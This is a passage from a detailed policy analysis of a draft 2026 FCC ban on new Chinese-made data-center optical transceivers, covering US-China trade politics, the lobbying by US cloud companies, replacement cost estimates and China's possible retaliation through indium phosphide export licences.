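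The FCC's listings were probably easier to reconcile with the truce than a Commerce rule would have been. A Commerce rule must concern a foreign adversary, so a data-center rule would have been openly aimed at China. The FCC's listings based on place of production cover every foreign country, and the administration can present them as support for American factories. In February, Cutler did not expect new technology restrictions before Trump's visit to Beijing, but the FCC listed foreign-made routers on 23 March.

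This explanation fits drones and routers better than it would fit a measure aimed only at Chinese transceivers. If the FCC named Innolight or limited the ban to Chinese modules, it would lose the diplomatic advantage of its recent listings. This is another reason to expect the final text to cover all foreign-made transceivers.

Commerce's inaction has also put political pressure on the administration. By November, according to Reuters, attention to the smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China, which the department had failed to address, was adding to that pressure.

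### The Supreme Court and the FCC's independence

On 29 June 2026, five weeks before Reuters disclosed the transceiver draft, the Supreme Court gave the president more power over agencies that Congress had designed to be independent. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a legal cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court upheld the firing and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The court reasoned that the president must be able to remove FTC members because the agency exercises executive power when it makes and enforces binding rules.

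The same reasoning appears to apply to the FCC, which also makes and enforces binding rules. The FCC's members already had even less protection, because the Communications Act does not explicitly limit the president's power to remove them, according to Radio Ink's *SCOTUS*. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court expands Trump’s power over the federal bureaucracy, with an exception* (2026).

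Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, said Congress had deliberately insulated the agency from political pressure. She warned in a statement that the Supreme Court's decision "puts at risk" that design (*Gomez on SCOTUS Decision on Independent Federal Commissions*, 2026).

The FCC was already following the president's lead before the ruling. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had described Trump's plans as the top priority, according to Communications Daily's *SCOTUS Signals That It Wouldn't Block Gomez's Firing* (2025). The ruling came too late to explain the drone and router listings. For transceivers, it mainly removes doubt about who makes the final decision. If Trump wanted to stop the draft to protect the truce, Carr would have little legal basis to resist, and the White House could also withhold the determination.

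The ruling could still affect the draft if the FCC lost its quorum. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff to an FCC chairman, noted in the Technology Policy Institute's *The “Particular Dangers” of Slaughter’s Impact on the FCC* that the Commission needs three members for a quorum and would fall short if Trump fired Gomez without replacing her. An FCC bureau could still try to list transceivers, since it did not need a Commission vote to list drones. But a supplier could challenge that listing under a 2010 Supreme Court decision, cited by Levin, that stops agencies from using delegation to avoid a quorum requirement. The supplier might have trouble getting to court, however, because a Commission without a quorum could not decide its appeal.

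### Proposals in Congress

Congress has been less cautious about the truce. In December 2025 it was "charging ahead" with new restrictions on China while the administration softened its language, according to AP's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill* (2025). The resulting fiscal 2026 defense authorization act bars the Pentagon from buying computers or printers made by Chinese companies, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Deterring China Legislative Summary*.

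The bill for fiscal year 2027 could extend such limits to data centers. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, against the use of Chinese components in data centers on military bases. American circuit-board manufacturers welcomed the amendment, according to *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* (Quesada, 2026). It could affect private companies that build data centers on those bases, but it would not restrict what they install elsewhere.

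The Army objected to two congressional proposals of this kind. A senior official told reporters that American industry did not yet make some of the necessary components, so the limits could make the data centers difficult to build. Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026) does not name the components. The objection matters for the FCC's draft because it comes from within the Pentagon, which could be asked to make the determination on transceivers or to decide who gets an exemption.

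A Senate defense bill takes a more gradual approach and would require a plan rather than a ban. The Pentagon would have 180 days to plan how to find and deal with electric grid equipment that foreign adversaries control, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The plan would also cover certain "computational facilities", which might include some data centers. The bill leaves the definition of that term to later guidance.

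The September 2026 bill on transceivers in sensitive government systems is also narrow. Congress could do much more by setting a deadline for a security decision on Innolight or Eoptolink, as it did for DJI. That would make it harder for the White House to shelve the transceiver ban to preserve the truce.

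## The objections of US cloud companies, and the draft's course to late 2026

While some members of Congress pushed for stricter limits, the biggest buyers of Chinese transceivers tried to stop the FCC's draft. A few weeks after the August reports, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the network-equipment maker Cisco met officials from the National Security Council and the White House's science and technology office.

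### What the companies told the White House

The executives said US firms could need up to a decade to comply with a ban, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in the November story published by AsiaOne. The executives also warned that China might retaliate by withholding indium phosphide. They argued more broadly that a ban would slow data-center construction and "irreparably damage" the US lead over China in AI, according to *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), ChinaTechNews' copy of an earlier Reuters story. Microsoft alone has 35 US data centers under construction and 134 planned.

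None of the six companies has commented on the reports, so the most detailed public version of their case comes from the Information Technology Industry Council, the lobbying group that wrote to the FCC in August. Its general counsel, John Miller, told Reuters that a ban threatened to "arguably grind" data-center construction to a halt. He said many cloud companies have already bought the AI chips for their new buildings, and those chips could sit unused without transceivers.

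That would be a serious danger if the FCC cut off all Chinese modules at once. It is much less likely under a ban on new models, because a data center that opens in 2027 could still use already authorized modules. Most of Microsoft's 35 sites under construction could probably open with those, but many of the 134 planned sites may need faster modules that do not exist yet.

An unnamed network equipment vendor went further, telling Fierce Network that a ban would halt "virtually" all data-center construction in the United States. The vendor noted that nobody makes transceivers in the country in large numbers, which is a good reason for concern. But construction would halt only if the ban also stopped imports of older models and of modules from other countries.

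### What "up to a decade" assumes

A ban on new models would only require cloud companies to stop buying those models, which they could do immediately. The decade must therefore refer to the time they would need to replace their Chinese suppliers. The reports do not specify how much of the supply chain the executives had in mind, and other estimates vary mainly because they assume different amounts.

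| Estimate | What would have to happen in that time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 to 24 months | Western manufacturers take over the volume of Innolight and Eoptolink | Counterpoint Research |
| Two to three years | Manufacturers set up a rushed operation in the United States | Two vendors, in Fierce Network |
| "Years" | Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet replace Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine | Cignal AI |
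| Five to ten years | The whole supply chain moves to the United States | The same two vendors |
| Up to ten years | US firms comply with a ban of unstated scope | Executives, in AsiaOne |

The companies' figure matches the upper end of the vendors' estimate for moving everything, including parts suppliers. The two figures may not be independent, since Cisco was at the White House meeting and is a network equipment vendor. But the vendors explained their estimate by pointing out that parts suppliers cluster around factories in China and Malaysia and that much of the skilled workforce is in Southeast Asia. A new American factory would therefore have to import its parts or persuade its suppliers to move too.

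A decade is therefore plausible if the FCC demands American modules made mostly from American parts. It is much too long if Japanese, Taiwanese and other allied suppliers can get exemptions, because they would not have to move their factories. It would also be too long if the ban covered only finished modules. One vendor told Fierce Network that a ban on lasers would be "a very different thing", because most lasers come through China. But Cignal AI says most high-end lasers are made outside China, and the shortage is in capacity to assemble and test modules.

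Some coverage understates the shortest estimate. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a guide from the electronic parts distributor Fusion Worldwide, says Western suppliers would need 12 to 24 months to absorb the Chinese volume. Counterpoint Research actually wrote that they lack the capacity to do so within that period, and it did not predict how long they would need.

The evidence suggests that a broad ban on Chinese modules, with exemptions for allied countries, would cause a shortage lasting at least two years and perhaps several more. The companies had an obvious reason to give officials the longest estimate they could defend, but even the lower estimates are far longer than the notice the FCC gave buyers of drones or routers.

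### Why a ban on new models would still matter

The pseudonymous blog irrationalanalysis argued in August that the measure was "not a huge deal", because buyers had already tested and approved every type of 1.6T module. If those modules also had FCC authorization, data centers could keep buying them after the ban.

This argument is right for about the first year, but AI data centers change module types often. They now buy more 800G modules than any other type and are adopting 1.6T, and 3.2T should enter production in 2028. Fusion Worldwide says that transceiver products change about every 18 months, though it sells transceivers and benefits when buyers worry about supply. At that pace, if the FCC published a ban in January 2027, a module launched that month would be due for replacement in mid-2028, about when 3.2T modules arrive.

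The ban could also affect 800G and 1.6T modules before then. Cignal AI expects manufacturers to revise their 1.6T modules many times, because that generation is still young, and to cut the cost of 800G modules again. It thinks the FCC would count such revisions as new. The FCC's treatment of routers supports this view, since AT&T's suppliers needed a waiver to replace a scarce memory module. Chinese manufacturers could keep selling the original designs but might not be able to make them more cheaply or replace a part they can no longer get.

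Buying from an American brand would not necessarily help. Nvidia sells transceivers under its own name but does not make them. Innolight and Eoptolink supply about 60% of its 800G modules, according to Counterpoint figures cited by Fusion Worldwide. Many buyers do not know who made the modules in their equipment, so they would first have to find out which of their future purchases were at risk.

### What replacement might cost

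The suppliers' revenue allows a rough estimate of how much more American cloud companies would pay for modules. The example below rests on these assumptions:

- Innolight earned $2.6 billion from data-center optics in the first quarter of 2026, and 60% of it came from US hyperscalers. Both figures are Cignal AI's, which puts the share at "over 60%".
- Eoptolink earned $1.1 billion, also according to Cignal AI. The example assumes that US hyperscalers provided 60% of that too.
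- Purchases continue at the same rate for a year, and the companies buy just as many modules after the ban as before.
- Smaller Chinese suppliers are left out.

On these assumptions, US hyperscalers spend $2.22 billion a quarter with the two suppliers, or about $8.9 billion a year. The table shows the extra annual cost if they had to replace a quarter, half or all of those purchases. One vendor told Fierce Network that customers expect to pay 5% to 7% more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expect the premium to be closer to 25%. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which a shortage doubles the price.

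| Share of purchases replaced | 7% premium | 25% premium | Price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.16 billion | $0.56 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 50% | $0.31 billion | $1.1 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 100% | $0.62 billion | $2.2 billion | $8.9 billion |

The effect of a ban on new models would start near the top row of the table and move down the rows as older models went out of use. The amounts would also grow with the market, which doubled in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

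Hyperscalers could afford most of these increases. Amazon recently added $20 billion to its planned capital spending for 2026 because of rising memory prices, according to Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*. That is about nine times what all hyperscalers together would pay to replace every Innolight and Eoptolink module at a 25% premium.

Delays could cost US cloud companies more. Counterpoint warns that shortages could delay new clusters by several quarters. The Foundation for American Innovation counts nearly 18,500 transceivers in a GB200 cluster. If two-thirds of them came from Chinese manufacturers, in line with their share of the world market, the operator would need to find about 12,300 elsewhere.

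If an operator owns $1 billion of AI chips that lose their value evenly over five years, every quarter they sit idle costs $50 million, before counting any lost sales. A 25% premium on modules would cost that much only if the operator bought $200 million of them, a fifth of what it paid for the chips. The operator could probably run part of the cluster while it waited, so the loss would be smaller. The example still explains why the companies' arguments to the White House were about supply and construction schedules.

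Smaller buyers have more reason to worry about price. Jimmy Yu of the research firm Dell'Oro said that transceivers were already in short supply and that a disruption would raise prices sharply for everyone, not only hyperscalers. One of the vendors feared that hyperscalers would buy up the scarce American-made equipment and leave too little for broadband and wireless companies. No broadband or wireless companies were among the six reported to be at the White House meeting.

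The ban's cost would depend as much on its design as on its breadth. In *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that the FCC's existing listings of products by place of production would cost US businesses about $4.4 billion over five years. It estimated that limiting these listings to goods made in foreign-adversary countries would eliminate $4.3 billion of that cost. CCIA (2026) used the study to urge the FCC to "target identifiable threats" instead of restricting products just because they were foreign.

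That approach would leave a large gap for transceivers. Innolight and Eoptolink have factories in Thailand, so a ban on modules made in China would cost American buyers relatively little and would leave them dependent on the same two companies. A ban based on ownership would close the gap but bring back most of the shortage.

### The case for going ahead

Supporters of a ban can point to evidence that dependence on Chinese suppliers is growing. Innolight's share of global data-center optics revenue rose from 25% to 34% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI, which opposes the ban. Sameh Boujelbene of Dell'Oro called transceivers "one of the largest remaining Chinese positions in the AI hardware supply chain", but warned of shortages.

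The House Select Committee on China responded to the report of Microsoft's lobbying by urging the FCC to "move forward". It wrote that a company on the Pentagon's list, such as Innolight, "should not be wiring America's data centers".

The companies' own estimate partly supports this position. If they need ten years to replace Chinese suppliers, they have a strong reason to start soon, but they have had little commercial reason to do so while Chinese modules were cheap and plentiful. The same estimate is an argument against a sudden ban, which would restrict supply long before the new factories opened. A restriction starting with 3.2T modules would address both points by giving manufacturers a deadline and about two years to prepare.

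Electronics360 named Coherent, Lumentum and Broadcom as the American companies that could gain new business. It noted that Coherent had recently signed a letter of intent for funding under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing.

Cignal AI doubts that Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent want to assemble the modules. It says they already sell the most profitable parts and would prefer to leave assembly to others. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, Sanmina and Jabil would be better placed to gain, but they would have to invest heavily and trust Washington not to reverse the rules six months later. Cignal AI concludes that nobody would benefit in the short term. That seems too sweeping, since a shortage would let any non-Chinese manufacturer with spare modules charge more for them.

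Both vendors who spoke to Fierce Network wanted incentives rather than tariffs. One praised a $42.5 billion federal broadband program that requires recipients to buy certain American-made equipment. For that program, the Commerce Department had asked manufacturers what they could realistically make in the United States, and the manufacturers knew that customers would pay extra for it. A Covered List entry can bar a Chinese supplier from the market, but it includes no such consultation and gives the factory meant to replace that supplier no guarantee of orders or higher prices.

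### The White House's claim about investment

The White House official who spoke to Reuters in November said that the FCC's recent restrictions had already brought billions of dollars in manufacturing investment and thousands of jobs. The story names no projects, so nobody can check the total.

Commitments on that scale are plausible. By September, the government had given conditional approvals to 21 router manufacturers and at least 15 drone companies, all of which had to submit plans with dates and committed spending. But those plans are not public, and a five-year spending commitment does not mean a factory has been built. Some of the companies may have planned to expand anyway.

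The claim is an even weaker argument for restricting transceivers. The largest relevant project, Coherent's expansion in Texas, began before the draft became public and relies on a $2 billion agreement with Nvidia. It shows that strong demand and a long-term customer can bring investment in optics without an import ban.

The official also left out the costs. CCIA estimates that the FCC's 2026 actions will cost US businesses $5.3 billion over five years, or $7.7 billion if the agency adopts its pending proposals. The FCC's figure is $489 million, but it covers only the rules of 22 July and leaves out the listings of drones, routers, inverters and robots. CCIA represents companies that oppose the restrictions, so its estimate deserves the same caution as the White House's. Both claims could also be true. If a company builds an expensive American factory to satisfy the Pentagon, the White House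 can count the money as investment while the company's customers pay higher prices.

### From August to December 2026

Many industry analysts did not take the draft very seriously at first. On the day of the Reuters report, Cignal AI said it did not expect the measure to last and left its market forecasts unchanged. It noted that the administration had exempted transceivers from tariffs in 2025 and that the Commerce Department had shelved its own restrictions after that year's trade truce.

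The administration also had a diplomatic reason to wait. Trump had visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and Xi was due in the United States in September. Some analysts suspected that officials had disclosed the draft to gain leverage before the visit, according to Fusion Worldwide. In early September, Arnold & Porter noted that the FCC had not announced any listing. The ban was still unpublished when Xi attended a state dinner at the White House on 24 September.

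Leverage could explain the delay, but so could a slow review or successful lobbying. The FCC had listed inverters and robots on 28 July, between the two leaders' meetings, so an approaching summit did not always stop it from acting. If the draft had been only a bargaining chip for September, officials would also have had less reason to keep working on it afterward.

The Morgan Stanley note of 1 October contained a possible compromise, in which restrictions might begin with 3.2T modules. According to 财经网's *海外政策猜想引发大跌 多家光通信公司回应* (2026), an article republished from Shanghai Securities News, the note also included a second condition that American companies might have to supply 65% of the value of a module's parts for it to be sold in the United States.

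Unlike the Buy American test for drones, this condition would depend on the nationality of the parts' suppliers, so it could let Innolight keep selling to American data centers. In a sample 3.2T module, electrical chips make up 35% to 42% of the cost of parts, and optical chips 25% to 32%. If the shares were 38% and 28%, a module assembled by Innolight with only American chips would pass with 66%. Replacing even a small share of those chips with Japanese or Chinese ones could make it fail.

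Chinese investors seem to have read the condition this way. When markets reacted on 8 October, shares in Yuanjie, a Chinese maker of laser chips, fell by the exchange's daily limit, while Innolight lost only 3.15% and Eoptolink 2.7%.

The source of Morgan Stanley's information is disputed. Everbright Photonics, another Chinese laser maker, said the bank's strategists had heard it from senior White House and FCC officials. An unnamed industry insider said it came entirely from a conversation with a legal team in Washington, and called the note speculation. In November, two of Reuters' sources confirmed that officials were considering the 3.2-terabit threshold, but they did not mention the 65% condition, so the evidence for that condition is much weaker.

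Reuters suggested that the threshold could avoid angering either American companies or Beijing, while giving US manufacturers time to expand. But it would fall short of the House committee's call for the FCC to keep out all new modules linked to China, since a 3.2T threshold would let Innolight introduce new 800G and 1.6T models for years.

Reuters disclosed Microsoft's lobbying on 10 November and the role of the other five companies about a week later. In the second story, Reuters reported that the lobbying had raised doubts about the measure but that the measure was now advancing. It attributed the momentum partly to reports about Nvidia's chief executive, which it said had strengthened calls in Washington for a tougher policy on Chinese technology. Shares in Coherent rose 2.2% and shares in Lumentum rose 1.5%, much less than their 8% to 10% gains in August. Investors may already have expected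 the news or doubted that a ban was close.

That story remains the latest substantial report on the draft. By early December the FCC had neither published a ban nor said it had dropped the idea, and little time remained to meet officials' original goal of publishing one in 2026. They could still meet that goal, because the FCC had listed drones, routers and inverters within three days of receiving a national security determination.

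## China's response

By early December 2026, China had apparently announced no retaliation for the transceiver draft. The day after Reuters disclosed the draft, China had announced a package of retaliation for the FCC's earlier listings of drones, routers, inverters and robots. American companies are most afraid that China might halt exports of indium phosphide, which Coherent and Lumentum need to make lasers.

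### What Chinese officials said

The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the August report by urging the United States to "stop smearing Chinese companies and threatening them with sanctions", according to Tom's Hardware. It promised "necessary measures" in response to "any action that causes material harm to its interests". The embassy did not define material harm or name a measure, which leaves Beijing free to do little about a narrow ban, such as one limited to 3.2T modules.

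In November the embassy told Reuters that Beijing "firmly opposes the US overstretching the concept of national security" and would "continue to do what is necessary" to defend Chinese companies, AsiaOne reported. This time it did not mention material harm, but it again named no specific measure. The change in wording may mean little, because Chinese officials reuse such phrases. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) had also accused the FCC of overstretching national security after the agency's April proposals on Chinese carriers and testing laboratories.

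Only the embassy appears to have commented on the draft, while the ministries in Beijing have responded to earlier FCC actions. On 30 July the commerce ministry urged Washington to revoke the inverter and robot listings immediately, according to China Daily's *China opposes US over import ban* (2026). On 5 August the ministry threatened further countermeasures if the United States imposed any new restrictions on China. That threat would cover a transceiver ban and, unlike the embassy's August warning, did not depend on how much harm the ban caused.

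The ministry issued a similar warning on 30 October, a day after the FCC voted to stop recognizing testing laboratories and certification bodies in China from December 2028. The ministry said it had repeatedly proposed talks on recognizing each other's testing and had received a negative response, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). China Daily's *China slams US restrictions on Chinese telecom carriers, testing labs* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry condemned the FCC's restrictions the same day.

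### The argument in state media

Chinese state media have mainly argued that the ban would hurt the United States. The state-run Science and Technology Daily published *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026) on 14 August. Eleven days later, the newspaper called the plan "a severe miscalculation" and part of an effort to restrict every stage of China's AI industry, from chips to robots.

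Both articles rely on Counterpoint Research, which doubts that American manufacturers could replace the Chinese volume within two years. Counterpoint also warned that hyperscalers would pay more and get less use out of their expensive AI chips, according to *US Ban on Chinese Optical Parts Hurts Hyperscalers, Report Says* (2026), a Bloomberg story that Counterpoint republished.

After Reuters reported Microsoft's lobbying, *GT Voice* (2026), an editorial column in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quoted the American lobbyist John Miller's warning about data-center construction and concluded that US AI development would be "among the first to pay the price".

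These sources are respectable, and neither is Chinese. But the newspapers don't mention that older models could still be sold. Science and Technology Daily cites Counterpoint's prediction that a comprehensive ban would have an "immediate and severe impact" on data-center operators. That prediction is hard to accept if operators can keep buying the older models.

Science and Technology Daily also cited a JPMorgan estimate from May that construction had not started on 60% of the US data-center capacity planned for completion by 2027. The newspaper presented this as a reason not to add another obstacle. The estimate also implies that many sites will not need transceivers for some time, and that shortages of electricity or transformers may delay them longer than a shortage of transceivers would.

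The newspaper's claim that a ban would "do little to contain China" is also doubtful, because Innolight depends heavily on American customers. State media also stress that American data centers depend heavily on Chinese modules, which supports the main premise of the officials who want the ban.

### How China retaliated for the earlier listings

On 5 August the commerce ministry and China's certification regulator announced countermeasures against the FCC and the US Department of Homeland Security. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), a report from the state news agency, gives the details. Four of the measures concerned trade and testing:

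- Exports to the United States of drones, drone parts and related technology on China's control list now face strict case-by-case review.
- Nobody in China may do business with Compliance Testing LLC, an American company that the ministry accused of helping the FCC.
- American certification bodies may no longer carry out follow-up factory inspections for China's compulsory product certification, which covers 106 types of product.
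- The ministry opened a national security investigation into imported printing and copying equipment that runs foreign software.

The fifth was a ban on dealings with six American organizations, in response to US sanctions over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang.

The ministry's spokesperson said FCC restrictions, including those on drones, routers, robots and inverters, had prompted the response, but did not mention transceivers. The timing was probably a coincidence, because five coordinated measures would be difficult to prepare overnight.

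It is harder to tell which American action set off the package. By then the drone listing was more than seven months old, the router listing more than four months old, and the inverter and robot listings eight days old. On 31 July Homeland Security had added 43 Chinese companies to its forced-labor list, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). The ministry complained particularly about that decision, which came a day after a video call between the two countries' trade negotiators. The FCC's listings might not have drawn such a response on their own.

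The FCC's neutral wording did not protect the United States from retaliation. Its listings covered goods from every foreign country, but Beijing still treated them as measures against China. A transceiver ban worded the same way might be easier to defend in public, but Chinese officials would probably still see it as aimed at China.

China also copied parts of the American approach. The printer investigation, its first national security investigation into foreign trade, will examine how much the country depends on foreign products and how well its own industry could replace them. US officials used similar reasoning about drones and routers. The new drone controls threaten the supply of Chinese parts to American drone makers, which the FCC's listing was supposed to help. A similar response to a transceiver ban would restrict what American module makers buy from China, most obviously indium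 phosphide.

The ministry called its countermeasures "generally restrained". That seems fair so far, since the drone controls require closer review but do not impose a ban, and the printer investigation has not yet led to any import restrictions.

### Licenses for indium phosphide

Manufacturers grow indium phosphide as a crystal and cut it into thin wafers, on which they build lasers and photodetectors. *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, Reuters, 2026) reports that fast optical links have no substitute for it. Silicon photonics modules generally still need an indium phosphide laser, because silicon is a poor light source.

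China has required licenses to export the material since February 2025. The rule, Announcement No. 10, also covers two indium compounds used in production and the related manufacturing technology (Zhou, 2026, *The Material Crunch*). China issued it on the day a new US tariff on Chinese goods took effect, so it was part of an earlier round of retaliation. Exports remain legal with a license, which officials can grant, refuse or delay.

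Sumitomo Electric of Japan and California-based AXT together make almost 80% of the world's indium phosphide wafers. JX Advanced Metals, also of Japan, makes about 10%. AXT makes most of its wafers in China and needs Beijing's permission to send them to American customers.

AXT received no export permits for about the first four months. Its indium phosphide revenue was only $3.6 million in the second quarter of 2025 (Semiconductor Today, *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*), but had reached $54.3 million by the third quarter of 2026 (Semiconductor Today, *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*).

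Licensing has been harder than these figures suggest. AXT needs no permit to sell within China, which provided more than half of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In May 2026 the company still called export permits its most significant challenge. The average price of a 6-inch wafer has risen 250% since the controls began, to $5,000, which implies an earlier price of about $1,400. Demand from AI data centers probably caused some of that increase.

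Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined the business delegation on Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 partly to raise the delays, three sources told Chen and Mo. American and Chinese negotiators had also discussed them before the summit. Later that month, China began approving a new batch of wafer exports, according to *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026), though people in the industry said this was too little to end the shortage. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing adjusts the flow of licenses to suit its relations with Washington.

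Since then the signs have been mixed. In June, China was preparing closer checks on exports of indium metal, the raw material, and buyers feared formal controls, according to The News International's *China tightens Indium exports checks amid rising AI demand* (2026). By November, AXT had most of the permits it needed for its fourth-quarter shipments, according to broker research summarized in CFi.CN's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026).

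### How a halt would reach Coherent and Lumentum

AXT is a major supplier to Coherent, which has paid it $25.4 million in advance for wafers. In July 2026 Lumentum signed a supply agreement with AXT that runs through 2031 and paid $43.5 million to reserve capacity. These contracts give the two companies higher priority with AXT, but they do not require the Chinese government to license the shipments.

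If China stopped issuing the licenses, Coherent and Lumentum could keep making lasers for a while from the wafers they had in stock. After that, they would have to find other suppliers or make fewer lasers. If they made fewer, Coherent would have fewer for its own modules, and both companies would have fewer to sell to other module makers. AXT's permit delays have already disrupted two Taiwanese suppliers of optical parts, VPEC and LandMark.

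A halt would do the most damage if it followed a broad US ban, because American data centers would need extra modules from Coherent and Lumentum just as the two companies ran short of material. A ban alone would mostly reduce assembly capacity. Retaliation would also worsen a laser shortage that is already severe. Lumentum is sold out through 2028, according to an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis.

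Japanese wafers could replace only some of AXT's. Sumitomo uses much of its own output, a person familiar with the industry told Chen and Mo, and a new wafer plant usually takes two to three years to build. Coherent is expanding in Texas, but it is unclear how much of the new capacity will make blank wafers and how much will turn purchased wafers into lasers. Only the capacity for blank wafers would make Coherent less dependent on AXT.

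China, which produces about 70% of the world's indium metal, could go further by restricting it. That could also affect wafer makers in Japan. Sumitomo said in June that the existing controls had not affected its production.

Beijing could respond without announcing a halt to exports. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group told Chen and Mo that China can "slow or condition" exports of the materials that module makers need. American companies might be unable to tell a deliberate slowdown from an ordinary backlog, and Beijing could end the slowdown without admitting to it.

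The direct cost to China would be small. Even if AXT had exported all $54 million of the indium phosphide it sold in the third quarter of 2026, that would be only about a fortieth of the roughly $2.2 billion estimated earlier for US hyperscalers' quarterly spending on modules from Innolight and Eoptolink. The main deterrent is possible US retaliation.

### China's other tools

Chinese law also gives Beijing several ways to punish particular companies or restrict trade.

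| Tool | What it allows | A past use |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth export controls | Licensing, delaying or refusing exports | In April 2025 China began to require licenses for seven rare earths after Trump raised tariffs |
| Unreliable entity list | Barring a foreign company from trading with or investing in China | In March 2025 China barred the American company Illumina from exporting gene-sequencing machines to China |
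| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Banning dealings with those who help to impose foreign sanctions on China, and freezing their assets | In August 2026 China put Compliance Testing LLC on its countermeasure list |
| Cybersecurity review | Restricting what operators of critical infrastructure may buy | In May 2023 China restricted purchases from the American memory-chip maker Micron |

Rare earths have been the most effective of these. China imposed its rare-earth controls in April 2025. Washington restricted chip-design software in May, partly to press China over the slow licensing, and lifted the restriction in July after the two sides reached a deal. Tom's Hardware gets the order wrong, writing that China banned exports in response to the software restrictions and that this made the White House back down. China did have leverage, but both governments were using their own controls to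 get the other to loosen its controls.

The Micron case is the closest Chinese parallel to the FCC's draft. The Cyberspace Administration of China said Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence. Science and Technology Daily criticized Washington's case against transceivers for the same omission. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centers in China because its business there had not recovered from the restriction.

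China has also restricted foreign chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had ordered data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Unlike the FCC's draft, the order applied to installed equipment, but it did not cover data centers without state funding.

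China's existing restrictions help American officials argue that a US ban would only match what China already does. The restrictions also leave American companies with less data-center business in China for Beijing to threaten. China could still put Coherent, Lumentum, Broadcom or Marvell on its unreliable entity list, but the Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink buy lasers or signal processors from all four.

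### What holds Beijing back

The Chinese module makers have the most to lose from an escalation. Innolight and Eoptolink earn most of their revenue outside mainland China. If China halted indium phosphide exports, it would reduce the supply of lasers they buy from Coherent and Lumentum. Zhou describes China as "both chokeholder and a sufferer" in the indium phosphide industry. A ban on new models would still let both companies sell older ones to American data centers, but an export halt could provoke Washington into ending those sales or restricting the signal processors they import.

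This restraint may weaken as China makes more of its own lasers and wafers, because a halt would then hurt Innolight less. AXT's sales to Chinese laser makers more than doubled in each of two consecutive quarters in 2026. Yunnan Germanium, a Chinese wafer maker, shipped 74% more indium phosphide wafers in 2025 than the year before, and it is investing 189 million yuan ($28 million) to raise its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year.

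The United States is also trying to reduce its dependence on China, so China's threat may weaken within a few years. Stopping licenses altogether would speed this up by giving American companies a stronger reason to pay for wafer plants elsewhere. Beijing therefore gains more from being able to delay licenses than it would from ending them.

The truce of October 2025 is another reason for caution. Chinese officials have repeatedly accused the FCC of violating the understanding between the two presidents, but they still appeal to it. When the commerce ministry announced its August countermeasures, its spokesperson said China "cherishes the hard-won stability" in trade relations, and in October the ministry said it remained open to talks. An open halt would risk what China gained from the truce. Slower licensing would risk less, and AXT's customers have already faced slow licensing for more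 than a year.
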